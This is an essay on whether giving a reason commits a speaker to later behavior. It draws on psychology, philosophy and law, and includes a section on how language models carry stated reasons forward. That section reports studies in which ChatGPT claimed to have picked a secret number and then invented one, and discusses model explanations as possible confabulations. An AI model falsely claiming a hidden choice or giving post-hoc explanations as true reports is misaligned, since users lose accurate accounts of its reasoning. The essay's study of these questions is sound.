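# Does giving a reason bind later behavior? Justification as self-commitment in people and language models

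## What would it mean for a stated reason to bind?

People give reasons to show that their choices were acceptable, but often these are not the reasons they made those choices. Psychologists have documented this habit for decades, and language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce explanations with the same defect. Less is known about whether giving such a reason affects what the speaker does later.

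In a blog post about his paper *Post hoc ergo propter hoc* (2017), the philosopher Jesse Summers describes someone who stops eating meat because a best friend did. When people ask why, she cites ethical concerns. Over time she comes to find these concerns convincing, and eventually they become her reasons for avoiding meat. Summers counts this change among the benefits of giving reasons.

### Three kinds of reason

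The word "reason" has three senses in that story. An explanatory reason is whatever explains why someone acted, whether or not she knows it. At the start, the friend's example explains why she changed her diet. A motivating reason is a consideration she acted on. If she thought "he has stopped, so I will too", the friend's decision was also her motivating reason. If his influence affected her without her noticing, it explains what she did but was not her motivating reason. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favor of an action. If the suffering of farm animals counts against eating them, it did so before she thought about it.

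The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses *Othello* to distinguish the three kinds of reason. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but his belief in it explains the killing, since the infidelity never happened. Nothing favors the killing. In other cases, one fact can be more than one kind of reason. The fact that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity may favor the tax and also be the finance minister's reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and would presumably talk about obesity in public. She would then be in roughly the same position as the new vegetarian, doing something that good reasons may well support, but for a different reason, while citing the good ones. Unlike the new vegetarian, she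 would know that the reasons she cited were not her own.

The vegetarian does not know it, and two more terms describe her position. Confabulation is a sincere but ill-grounded account of why one acted, which the speaker gives without realizing that it is ill-grounded. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, illustrates it with a classic experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people to choose among four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical. People mostly took the one furthest to the right, and then talked about its softness or color. (Later researchers have disputed whether position really drove the choices. Bortolotti thinks the answers are evidence of confabulation either way.)

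She then imagines two of these shoppers, who both answer "Why did you choose this pair?" by saying it was the brightest. Roberto takes the question as a request for the cause of his choice, and confabulates. Swati takes it as a request for a justification, so she is trying only to name something that would make the choice a good one, not to report what moved her. Her answer also fails, because her pair was no brighter than the others, but it fails as a justification, not as self-knowledge. The two cases are hard for an observer to tell apart, in people or in models.

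The other term, rationalization, has a wider and a narrower sense. In the wider sense, used in *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020), a person who has already acted concocts beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, whether or not a bias is involved. Cushman adds that people often go on to adopt these beliefs and desires, which is why one would expect an invented reason to matter later. Many philosophers use the word more harshly. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016), it applies only when some distorting factor steers the search for reasons. In the paper's example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill, and she keeps it, telling herself that last week's papers were wet and that everybody does the same. Without these excuses she would probably have found others, but she would not have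 thought them good enough if she hadn't wanted to keep the money.

### Being moved and being answerable

Suppose the new vegetarian orders a steak a month after telling everyone about her ethical concerns. Would she have ordered it sooner, or more often, if she had never mentioned ethics? Can her friends fairly hold her words against her?

A stated reason could bind causally or normatively. It binds causally if stating it makes the speaker's later choices fit it more often than they otherwise would. It binds normatively if stating it makes the speaker open to fair criticism for later choices that ignore it. We need data to tell whether a reason binds causally, and an argument to show that it binds normatively. Either kind of binding can occur without the other.

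The steak shows that a stated reason can bind a person normatively even if it has no effect on her behavior. *When vegetarians eat meat* (Rosenfeld and Tomiyama, 2019) notes that surveys over two decades have found many self-described vegetarians who occasionally eat meat. One lapse does not prove that a person's stated reasons have no effect on her, since she may eat far less meat than she would without them. But her friends can object without knowing whether that is true. If she told them that eating animals is wrong, the steak calls for an explanation, even if telling them never changed what she ate.

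Stating a reason can also change a speaker's behavior without committing her to it. Suppose a student in a debating class draws a side by lot and argues that shoppers should pay more for fairly traded goods. Over the next few weeks, her own argument leads her to buy them more often than she used to. But if she had bought the cheapest coffee right after the debate, nobody could fairly have accused her of going back on anything, because everyone in the room knew that her side had been chosen by chance.

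Causal binding is also not obviously good. Schwitzgebel and Ellis list "overcommitment to what you said yesterday" among the factors that distort reasoning, along with racial bias and home-team bias. If Dana keeps the wrong change a second time because she has already said that turnabout is fair, her consistency is not admirable.

### How a language model carries its words forward

A person who gives a reason on Monday can remember it on Friday, or forget it and still be changed by having given it. A stated reason can affect a language model's later behavior in fewer ways, which follow from how the model produces text.

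A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that the text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for each possible next token. A selection rule then picks one, either by taking the highest score or by making a random draw that favors high scores. The new token joins the text and the cycle repeats. The weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model responds to any text, do not change during this process. The developer set them earlier, in training. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), the model first learned to predict the next token across a large body of text and was then trained further on an assistant's replies.

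An earlier statement can therefore affect a later one by two routes. One is the context window, the text the model can read while producing its next word, including its own earlier output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the data used in training. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. So if a model has written that it recommends a coffee because the growers got a fair price, that sentence is among the causes of everything it writes later in the conversation, as long as the sentence stays in the window.

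A stated reason may not stay in the context window. When a conversation grows too long, a service can replace the older messages with a summary, as Anthropic's *Compaction* describes, and any reason the summary leaves out is lost. Many current models also write out hidden reasoning before the visible answer. Anthropic's newer models keep that reasoning in the window by default, but with its older models the system strips it from earlier turns and keeps only the answer. Later answers from an older model may therefore have only the stated reason to build on, without the considerations that led to the choice.

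The other route is through the weights, which a stated reason can affect only if someone trains a model on it. Ordinary use does not always lead to training. OpenAI's *Conversation state* says that the company does not train on data sent through its API, the interface for software developers, without explicit consent. Without such training or a memory feature that copies notes between chats, a new conversation begins with no trace of any reason the model gave in the last one.

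Neither route is available for anything the model never wrote down. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE", then some turns later asks what the number was. Suppose the game is run many times, with the model always producing its highest-scoring token until the last question and then sampling its answer at random. The answers can differ between runs even though every run was identical up to the final reply, so no run can have held a secret number of its own. Yet in five games reported in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), ChatGPT claimed every time to have picked a number, and four times it made one up when the player asked for it. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar failure in a wider set of models, most of which favored the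 number 7.

Explanations are open to the same doubt. If a model picks a coffee and a user then asks why, the choice is already in the text from which the model builds its explanation. Shkolnikov argues that such an explanation may be a confabulation, generated after the choice without describing what caused it. The explanation may also happen to be right, since the model can usually still read the text that led to the choice. We can't tell which from the explanation alone. Either way, once the model has written the explanation, it is in the context window and can influence what follows.

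### What a decisive experiment would look like

Causal binding is a claim about a difference, so the way to test it is to change the stated reason and nothing else.

Start with people. Everyone in the experiment makes the same choice, a coffee that is both the cheapest on the shelf and fairly traded. Half of them, at random, state the price as their reason. The other half state the ethics. Later they all choose again, and this time the cheap coffee is not fairly traded and the fairly traded one costs more. Suppose that 60 percent of the ethics group and 45 percent of the price group now take the ethical coffee. (These figures are invented, as are all those for this experiment.) The effect of the stated reason is the difference between the two:

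60% − 45% = 15 percentage points

The first coffee has to satisfy both reasons. Otherwise the groups would make different first choices, and that difference might explain the later gap. The experimenter also has to assign the reasons at random. If people picked their own, those who already cared about growers would tend to say so, and they would buy the ethical coffee later whatever they had said. The gap might then be just as large even if stating a reason had no effect.

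Two more groups and a larger sample would make the result easier to interpret. A group that states no reason would give a baseline. If 50 percent of that group choose the ethical coffee, mentioning ethics raised the figure by 10 points and mentioning price lowered it by 5. Another group could read the ethical reason on a card without stating it. If 60 percent of them also choose the ethical coffee, the reminder accounts for the increase, and stating the reason as one's own added nothing. With 50 people in each of the two main groups, the 95 percent confidence interval for a 15-point gap runs from about −4 to 34 points, but with 400 in each it narrows to about 8 to 22.

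No result of this kind would settle whether a stated reason binds normatively. In the invented data, 40 percent of the ethics group bought the cheap coffee. Whether anyone may fairly criticize those people depends on what they committed themselves to by giving their reason, which the percentages cannot show. Also, the harder the experimenter presses people to state a particular reason, the more these people resemble the student who drew her side by lot.

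The same test works on a language model with little change. The experimenter writes a short conversation in which a user asks for a coffee recommendation and the model recommends the one that is both cheap and fairly traded. The answer cites price in one version and ethics in the other, and every other word is the same. The second question then puts price and ethics in conflict. The same model can go through both versions without remembering the first during the second, which no human participant can do. The experimenter can also compare the scores the model gives the two coffees instead of counting answers.

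There is little doubt that inserted text can change a model's choice of action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers edited a model's reasoning partway through so that it pointed to the action the model currently ranked second. The edit switched the model's top choice every time when the model had so far given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was already 0.95 or more. But these edits supplied an action, and we wouldn't say that the model had committed itself to words a researcher inserted.

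Models can also sometimes tell whether they wrote a piece of text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models continue their own text with more certainty than text from another model, and that they can report when someone has inserted words into their reply. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models usually disowned a word that the experimenters had planted in their answer and called it an accident. A model that treats a planted reason as foreign might ignore it, and a test that relies on planted reasons would then understate how far the model's own reasons bind it.

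Shkolnikov's chain of causes suggests a way around this. An experimenter can have the model write its own reason many times from exactly the same text, with hidden reasoning switched off. In some runs it will cite price and in others ethics. The model's state is identical until the runs diverge, so only the random draw of tokens separates them, which in effect assigns the reason at random. This makes the two sets of runs comparable without forging a reason. The method requires a model that gives both reasons reasonably often.

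Few experiments come close to this design. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) inserted a position on a low-stakes preference into a model's earlier answer, then asked for a final choice. It varied the position but not the reason for it, and some models detected the insertion or returned to their usual preference. Much of the classic work on people also varies the choice rather than the reason. In the standard method Cushman reviews, people choose between two things they like about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and afterwards value the chosen one more. In a later version, experimenters tricked people into believing they had subliminally chosen between Greece and Thailand, and people came to like the country they thought they had picked more. These results make it plausible that people adopt the beliefs they invent, but they don't show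 whether someone who says she chose the toaster because it was sturdy is more likely to choose a sturdy kettle later than someone who cited the toaster's price.

Studies that do ask for reasons can leave the same gap. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) put questions about affordable housing to three models, sometimes asking for a rationale before the choice. The rationale-first answers differed from the models' direct choices in 21 percent of cases for Qwen, 30 percent for Phi and 35 percent for Gemma. Phi's choices also differed from its direct ones about 21 percent of the time when the rationale came second, so its 30 percent is weaker evidence that giving a reason first had an effect. For the other two, giving a reason first clearly changed something. But the experimenters didn't control which rationale each model gave, so the results don't show whether a different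 reason would have led to a different choice.

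## Why would people hold themselves to the reasons they give?

Some researchers think people keep to the reasons they give because those who heard them would think less of them if they didn't. Cushman thinks people keep to an invented reason because it often contains something true, so adopting it helps them make better decisions later. These explanations lead to different predictions about when a stated reason will bind.

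### Reasons for an audience

The social explanation grew out of work by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. Their 2011 paper *Why do humans reason?* argued that the main function of reasoning is to produce and judge arguments, rather than to help individuals learn more and decide better, as traditionally thought. A function, in their sense, is an effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. People both walk and run on their feet, but human feet are better suited to walking, which suggests that walking is their main function. Similarly, reasoning sometimes corrects mistakes, but on this theory it is best suited to arguing.

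Arguments solve a problem in communication. Listeners gain from what others tell them, but a dishonest speaker can mislead them, so they consider how competent and well-meaning the speaker is and whether the claim fits what they already believe. These checks can also make them reject something true. A speaker they do not trust enough can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept, then showing that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. The theory also explains the well-known tendency to look for reasons that support what one already thinks. This tendency hinders a search for the truth, but it helps someone who is trying to win an argument.

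The new vegetarian wants her choice to look sensible, not to convert anyone. Mercier and Sperber's *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) accounts for cases like hers by adding justification as a second function of reasoning. Their *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (2019) summarizes the argument. Humans cooperate with people outside their families more than any other primate does, so they need to know who will be a competent and fair partner. Nobody can watch everyone else, and conduct is often open to several interpretations, so people rely on testimony and gossip, which together form a reputation. A bad reputation drives partners away, so everyone has an incentive to explain their own conduct and to check the explanations that others give.

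In this theory, a justification succeeds if the audience accepts it, whether or not it is accurate. The vegetarian's friends can judge whether animal suffering is a good reason to avoid meat, but they usually can't check whether it motivated her. An ability that evolved to win acceptance would need to be good at finding considerations that other people find reasonable, but not at finding the actual causes of behavior. Speakers may well name the real motive when they know it and it is presentable, but when it is hidden or embarrassing they can give another reason.

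The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, calls such reasons "advertised normative reasons", considerations that people present to themselves and others as good reasons. They need not be motivating reasons, since people often confabulate them, and they need not be good reasons. He quotes the 2017 book's claim that the main role of reasons is "to explain and justify after the fact the conclusions we have reached".

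Mercier and Sperber also expect people to be lazy about the reasons they produce. It takes less effort to start with something banal and improve it if the listener objects than to prepare a strong case in advance. If they are right, the reason a person is later held to may be the first passable one that came to mind.

Dogramaci doubts that any of this explains how reasoning evolved. He argues that a bias toward one's own side helps speakers spread the beliefs they already hold, but spreading those beliefs may not benefit them. Someone who convinces others of her views on where to find food may end up with more food or with less. He also argues that managing a reputation is not a plausible evolutionary function of reasoning. These are serious objections to the theory as evolutionary history. But however reasoning evolved, people might still judge each other by the reasons they give, and speakers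 might know this.

### What a justification promises

The theory explains why people offer reasons, but it makes it harder to see why they would act on them. Suppose the new vegetarian talks about animal suffering only because it satisfies her friends. Once they are satisfied, she could forget the reason by the next meal. Cushman noticed this difficulty, writing that theories about managing impressions seem at first to explain only why people express rationalizations to others, not why they change their own beliefs to match. He mentions one answer, that people tell a story more convincingly when they believe it, and accepts that this is probably part of the truth.

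Altay and Mercier (2020) replied to Cushman in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, printed alongside his paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They agree that a theory has to explain why past rationalizations guide behavior, and they count it as a strength of Cushman's theory that it does. But they explain it differently, arguing that a justification commits the speaker.

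On this account, a person who justifies a choice conveys that she shares her listeners' values, that those values led to her choice, and that she will keep following them. When the vegetarian says she gave up meat because of how farms treat animals, her friends learn that she cares about animals as they do, that this is why she changed her diet, and that they can expect her to refuse meat at dinner next month.

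Altay and Mercier argue that without the promise about the future, the rest would be largely worthless. The friends want to know what sort of person she is, and they learn very little about that from a value she acted on once and may drop by Friday.

According to Altay and Mercier, the vegetarian's promise has some credibility because she implicitly accepts that her reputation will suffer if her message proves unreliable. They compare this with moral condemnation. Someone who condemns a behavior commits herself to avoiding it, and people dislike those who do what they have condemned. The risk to the vegetarian's reputation gives her friends some grounds for believing her and gives her a motive to keep her word.

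This argument connects normative binding with causal binding. Giving a reason exposes the vegetarian to criticism, and because she expects the criticism, she eats less meat. But expected criticism can change behavior even if it is unfair. The student who drew her side of the debate by lot had committed herself to nothing. Still, classmates who missed the draw might call her a hypocrite for buying the cheapest coffee, so she might buy the fairly traded kind to avoid trouble.

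The argument also implies a limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a steak is worth 5 points to the vegetarian and her friends' good opinion is worth 50. If she weighs nothing else, she will order the steak whenever the chance of losing their good opinion is below

5 / 50 = 10%

When she is alone in a foreign city, the chance of being found out might be close to zero. If her reputation were all that held her to her reason, she would eat steak there without hesitation. The argument could be extended to such cases, since people are rarely certain that nobody will find out, and being consistent may be easier than keeping track of who is watching. Altay and Mercier do not spell this out, and they note that people seem to care more about appearing consistent than about being consistent. They also leave open whether the speaker has promised never to eat meat or only to give animals some weight.

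### Learning from what one has already done

Cushman does not mention an audience when he explains why people keep to invented reasons. He starts with cognitive dissonance, the best-known theory of rationalization, which holds that a mismatch between thought and action feels unpleasant and that people change their beliefs to relieve it. He thinks this is true but incomplete, just as "people eat because they are hungry" leaves out that hunger evolved because the body needs food. Dissonance theory similarly doesn't explain why it would be useful to change one's beliefs to fit something one has already done.

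Rationalization is often useless. Suppose someone wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room by mistake. If she concludes that she never wanted cookies, she now has a false belief. If all behavior came from sound reasoning or mistakes, rationalization would only do harm. But people also act from instincts, habits and social norms. These tend to be useful even though nobody reasoned their way to them, because natural selection, reward and cultural evolution have shaped them. An action that comes from one of these sources can carry information that the person has never put into words.

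Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct. The infant does not yet believe that heights are dangerous and has no desire to avoid falling. It then constructs and adopts the belief that heights are dangerous, which would have made the retreat sensible. That belief did not cause the retreat, but it is true, and the infant can use it in planning, whereas the instinct only makes it pull back at an edge. Cushman calls such transfers of information between the systems that guide behavior "representational exchange".

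He makes the same point about norms. An indigenous Fijian taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women from eating certain kinds of seafood. Most of these are toxic and especially risky for a fetus or an infant, but most mothers simply follow the norm. A mother who rationalized her own avoidance might conclude that this seafood is dangerous. She could then decide not to feed it to sick people either, which she could not have learned from the taboo alone. She would sometimes be wrong, since the taboo also covers a few harmless related species.

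What keeps people from inventing absurd reasons? Cushman describes the process as roughly an application of Bayes' rule:

P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

Here *a* is the action, and *d* and *b* are the desires and beliefs that might lie behind it. Their probability given the action is proportional to how likely they would make the action, multiplied by how likely they were beforehand. Someone who recoils from a snake could attribute it to a belief that snakes bite or a belief that snakes shoot crossbows. Either belief would explain the recoil, but only the first was likely beforehand. Cushman does not claim that people perform this calculation, since simpler processes could approximate it. Computer scientists use the same kind of inference, called inverse reinforcement learning, to work out an agent's goals from its behavior.

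The new vegetarian fits this account reasonably well. People who copy a friend, as she did, often gain something worthwhile, and if her ethical concerns are good reasons, she gains by adopting them. She can now use them to think about eggs or leather shoes, where her friend may have set no example. On this account, she keeps to her reason because it has become her own, whether or not anyone else has heard it.

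The philosopher Adina Roskies (2020) points out in *Rationalization and the status of folk psychology* that if invented reasons go on to cause later actions, later explanations that cite them will mostly be true. A vegetarian who has avoided meat for years out of concern for animals is no longer confabulating when she gives that as her reason, even if she invented it at first.

### Being easy to predict

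A third explanation is that people who act on their stated reasons are easier to work with. It comes from Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), who found a problem in Cushman's account. In *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, they ask what happens when someone rationalizes the same behavior repeatedly. Suppose a mixture of impulses leads a dog owner to walk along the road instead of the river. She decides that she must be afraid of the river path, and she adopts the fear. The next day she still has the original impulses, and the fear adds to them. Her reluctance is again stronger than her fear can explain, so she rationalizes again and becomes more afraid.

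Suppose her original impulses amount to 10 points of reluctance. After the first walk she adds 10 points of fear to account for them. On the second day her reluctance is 20 points, but her fear explains only 10, so she adds another 10 points of fear. On the third day her reluctance is 30. After enough walks she is terrified of the river, though she has learned nothing new about it, because she has counted the same impulse as new evidence every time. This would do no harm if her impulses were always right, but then, as Stanford and colleagues remark, letting reasoning influence the decision would have had no advantage.

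She could avoid the error by noticing that the same impulse lay behind every walk and counting it once. But she would need to know where her reluctance came from, and people who rationalize generally don't. In his response, Cushman suggests that the mind may weigh which of its systems to trust before it moves information from one to another. That might limit the error, but he does not discuss the repeated counting.

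Stanford and colleagues agree that rationalization is useful on the whole. They think much of its value comes from making a person's motives more coherent and her behavior easier to predict, which makes her a more attractive partner. The philosopher Neil Levy (2020) argues similarly in *Rationalization enables cooperation and cultural evolution* that people who can predict one another can divide up a shared task without getting in each other's way or duplicating work. He adds that when a person states her beliefs, others can tell which parts of her behavior are worth copying and can criticize her thinking, which can benefit her too.

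Coherence may matter more to observers than to the person being observed. In *Rationalization: Why, when, and what for?* (2020), Saxe and Nettle note that someone's competing desires and fears can make their behavior confusing to others, and suggest that a simplified account makes it easier to follow. Yong, Li and Kanazawa go further in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing* and describe humans in general as coherence-seeking animals.

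None of these benefits would last if people ignored the reasons they gave, so on these accounts, too, we should expect stated reasons to guide behavior. These accounts overlap with Mercier and Sperber's account. Stone's *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*, a review of their 2017 book, quotes their description of giving reasons as a way to "establish reputations and coordinate expectations".

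But someone can be predictable without being committed to shared values. A man who says that he always buys the cheapest coffee, and always does, is predictable, but he has claimed no value that his friends admire. If the vegetarian's friends cared only about predicting her behavior, an unexpected request for steak would only inconvenience whoever cooks for her. Predictability alone would not explain why they might feel let down, but something like the promise that Altay and Mercier describe could.

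### Where the explanations disagree

Cushman thinks social theories and his own each explain part of what rationalization is for. Altay and Mercier reply that the theories make conflicting predictions, so evidence could favor one over the other. They compare the theories on whether an audience matters, which attitudes change, and whether the adopted beliefs are accurate.

Rationalization should depend much more on having an audience if it evolved to protect reputations than if it evolved to improve decisions. Altay and Mercier cite experiments in which people were less likely to feel dissonance or to rationalize when their actions were private. That supports the social theory, though it does not show that private rationalization never happens. Cushman cites studies in which people came to prefer what they had chosen even when they could not remember choosing it, and he notes that the same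 effect appears in other primates. Concern for reputation seems unlikely to explain either result.

The primate studies also complicate another of Altay and Mercier's arguments. Altay and Mercier say that if rationalization evolved to improve decisions, it would be puzzling that only humans do it, since other animals also have instincts and habits and face complex decisions. But whether only humans do it depends on what counts as rationalization, because a monkey's preferences can shift after a choice even though it can't tell anyone why it chose. The social theory may therefore be right about stated reasons even if an older, simpler process produces the shift in preference.

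The argument about attitudes seems weaker. Psychologists distinguish explicit attitudes, which people can report, from implicit ones, which show up in quick associations. Altay and Mercier cite evidence that dissonance changes only explicit attitudes. They argue that a process for improving decisions should change both kinds, since both affect decisions, whereas a process for managing reputations needs to change only the beliefs people can share. But in Cushman's account, rationalization moves information from instinct, habit and norms into the beliefs and desires people reason with. Quick associations seem more like the source of that information than its destination. If so, his account also predicts that rationalization changes mainly explicit beliefs.

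The most direct test of Cushman's theory is whether the adopted beliefs are accurate, because the theory requires them to be useful on average. Altay and Mercier point out that in the standard dissonance experiments, people end up with less accurate beliefs, such as that a boring task was not so boring. They add that people who have to justify a decision often choose what is easiest to defend rather than what is best. Stanford and colleagues cite evidence from moral judgment. People persuaded by an argument to change their view on the morality of the death penalty also changed their minds about whether it deters crime. In experiments by Stanford and colleagues, people thought that a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, even though the circumstances were otherwise the same. Participants in these studies adjusted factual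 beliefs to fit a moral judgment, but they were not explaining their own conduct, so the results bear on rationalization only indirectly.

Cushman answers that the laboratory is the wrong place to look for accuracy. Experimenters usually get people to make a random or even foolish choice, so that only rationalization can explain a later change of mind. This is good experimental design, but it leaves participants nothing true to discover. In the Greece and Thailand experiment, for example, the supposed choice carried no information about what anyone liked. Cushman thinks this may also be why the measured effects tend to be small. By contrast, a customer in a travel agency who feels drawn to Greece but can't yet say why might learn something real by asking herself.

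This is a fair reply, but the theory still has little positive evidence. Cushman mentions research on a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. People who give the right answer often cannot say at first why it is right, but find a sound explanation after a moment's thought. This shows that a reason found afterwards can be a good one, but not that finding it leads to better choices later. Saxe and Nettle ask for evidence of that effect. If Cushman is right, training people to rationalize should improve their plans, and preventing them from doing so should make their plans worse. They think some findings may fit, such as the success of cognitive behavioral therapy in improving problem solving. But they note that people who brood constantly over their past actions tend toward depression and anxiety and do not plan especially well.

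### What Cushman's reply leaves open

In his response to the commentaries, Cushman divides rationalization by function. Self-serving rationalization casts a person's conduct in a favorable light and generally makes her reasoning worse, while self-benefitting rationalization extracts useful information from her conduct and generally makes her reasoning better. He leaves open whether the same mental mechanism does both or separate mechanisms merely look alike.

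He then sorts the social functions that his critics proposed. He thinks people who adopt their group's beliefs in order to belong are probably rationalizing in the self-serving way. He places coordination and communication on the self-benefitting side and welcomes them as additions to his theory. He observes that a stated reason is often more useful to a listener than a bare instruction. For example, someone with a peanut allergy who is told only "Eat these cookies!" may come to harm, but will know to avoid them if the speaker explains that she eats them because she loves the peanuts.

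In this response, Cushman counts Altay and Mercier among those who think that most rationalization is self-serving, and he mentions them again in connection with persuasion and group cohesion, but he does not discuss their argument about commitment. The omission matters because that argument does not fit neatly on either side of his division. Suppose a speaker gives a purely self-serving reason, one that flatters her but is useless as a guide to anything. Cushman's account of self-benefitting rationalization gives her no cause to keep acting on it, but Altay and Mercier's argument does, because she has told people that she will. Evidence that people later act on reasons they invented therefore can't by itself show that those reasons were useful to them.

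The theories' predictions differ most clearly when a person states a reason without believing it, or believes one without stating it. The corrupt finance minister, who never acted on her own talk of child obesity, has learned nothing from her behavior, so Cushman's theory doesn't predict that she will change course. But if she later proposes to cut school sports, voters can quote her speech back at her, and Altay and Mercier would expect that risk to influence her. A man who gives up meat because a friend did might privately decide that he cares about animals and never mention it. Cushman would expect the thought to influence what he eats, but on Altay and Mercier's argument he has made no promise to anyone and would not damage his reputation by ordering steak.

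## What does giving a reason commit a speaker to, and can a language model be committed?

Altay and Mercier compare a justification to a promise, but they do not say what the speaker has promised. Courts often face the same question because they publish their reasons and lawyers quote those reasons to them in later cases.

### From one decision to the next

In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer observes that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that she has the same reason to prescribe it to similar patients, though something else may outweigh that reason in a particular case.

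This generality commits the speaker. Schauer imagines telling a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it helps feed starving children in Africa. The friend asks him to give to another charity that does the same. Schauer might point to a difference between the charities or say that he has run out of money, but he needs some answer, because he is "at least presumptively committed" to the reason he gave.

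Courts commit themselves in the same way. *Brown v. Board of Education* concerned the segregated schools of Topeka, Kansas, but the US Supreme Court's reason, that separate schools are inherently unequal, ruled out segregated public schools everywhere. A court that also gives a reason for its reason commits itself to more. In *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the Court struck down a ban on using contraceptives on the ground that such bans restrict privacy. Lawyers could then appeal to privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception.

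In a hypothetical workplace, a manager lets Priya work from home on Fridays and tells the team he agreed because her commute takes two hours each way. Over the next few months, three colleagues ask for the same arrangement.

Tom does the same job as Priya and also travels two hours each way, so the manager's reason applies to him too. If the manager refuses and can't point to a difference between them, Tom can fairly complain, even though nobody promised him anything.

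Ana has the same commute, but on Fridays she trains new staff, who need her there in person. The manager can refuse her without going back on his reason, as long as he counts her commute in her favor and explains what outweighed it. Schauer describes a similar burden in court. A lawyer who doesn't want the words of an earlier opinion to apply must explain why they shouldn't, while the opposing lawyer can simply quote them.

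Omar lives twenty minutes from work by car, but he is training for a race and cycles in by a route that takes two hours. Does the manager's reason cover him, even though the manager never foresaw a case like his?

Schauer discusses this kind of trouble through a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller about an imaginary rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart thought the rule plainly covered cars, and that a judge would need to consider its purpose only in doubtful cases, such as bicycles and roller skates. Fuller replied with the case of a working army truck that some citizens want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck seems clearly to be a vehicle, yet keeping it out for that reason would be absurd. Schauer thinks Fuller was wrong to suggest that words have no meaning outside a particular context, but right that following a rule's clear words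 can lead to a bad result.

Omar's request is more like the truck than the roller skates, because "two hours" is not vague and his journey does take two hours. The manager would probably say he meant unavoidable travel. Most of the team would accept that, but the manager would then be following a slightly different reason from the one he announced.

He could hardly have prevented this by thinking harder. Schauer points out that a court that gives a reason commits itself in future cases whose details it cannot foresee, and that a broader reason commits it in more of them. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, adds that judges tend to see the case in front of them as more typical of later cases than it is. The manager had Priya in mind, so he pictured commuters like her.

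This is one reason institutions sometimes stay silent or say as little as they can. A court that wants to avoid constraining its later decisions may choose a narrow reason that decides the present case and little else. If the manager had said only that he and Priya had agreed on Fridays, Tom would have had less to quote.

Schauer argues that giving a reason creates a commitment because other people reasonably rely on it, much as they rely on a promise. Suppose Tom hears the manager's reason and signs a lease on a cheaper flat two hours away. If the manager then refuses him, Tom can complain about more than inconsistency, because he signed the lease relying on what the manager said.

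On this account, a reason commits the speaker whether or not it produced the decision. Schauer describes a view common among lawyers, that judges often sense the right outcome before looking for legal support. He concludes that many opinions are not fully candid. People who read them still rely on the published reason. Even if the manager really gave Priya her Fridays because he feared she would resign, Tom's complaint is just as valid.

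Courts sometimes abandon a reason they have given. In *Shelley v. Kraemer*, the Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce private agreements that kept Black families out of neighborhoods. Its reason was that private discrimination becomes an act of the state whenever the state enforces it. That reason would also have covered racist wills and trespass complaints made out of racial hostility, but the Court did not extend it to them. When lawyers call such decisions "unprincipled", they assume that the Court's reason bound it normatively, though the later cases show that it did not bind the Court causally, or at least not for long.

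### Keeping score

The philosopher Robert Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. Participants keep track of which claims each person is committed to and which each is entitled to make. When someone asserts something, the others add that claim to her score, along with whatever follows from it. They may repeat the claim on her authority, and she has to defend it if challenged.

Reasons for action fall under the same rules. Brandom, in *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, argues that giving a reason always involves making a claim. The manager claimed that Priya's commute takes two hours. He also inferred from her long commute that she should be allowed to work from home on a Friday. Tom can state that inference as "If someone travels two hours each way, that is a reason to let them work from home." For Brandom, putting an inference into an "if" sentence turns something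 people were already doing into a claim they can discuss, so Tom can now ask the manager whether he accepts it.

A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. If Priya's journey turns out to take forty minutes, the manager loses his entitlement to the claim but stays committed to it until he withdraws it. He can also be committed without realizing it. His reason applies to Tom as soon as he gives it, even if he has never asked where Tom lives.

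Brandom models commitment on obligation and entitlement on permission. In *How Normative Is Brandom's Inferentialism?*, Laurier argues that this comparison cannot be right, and doubts that commitment in Brandom's sense is normative at all. If Laurier is right, calling the manager committed may mean only that a conclusion about Tom follows from what the manager said. Refusing Tom would then be inconsistent, but the inconsistency alone would not wrong anybody.

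Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, takes the stronger view that speakers have obligations to particular hearers. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes that friend a true statement, made on good grounds. If the friend walks there and finds it closed, the speaker owes the friend an apology. Schauer's point about reliance fits this view, since Tom has a complaint that a stranger who noticed the same inconsistency would not have.

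### Which excuses remain

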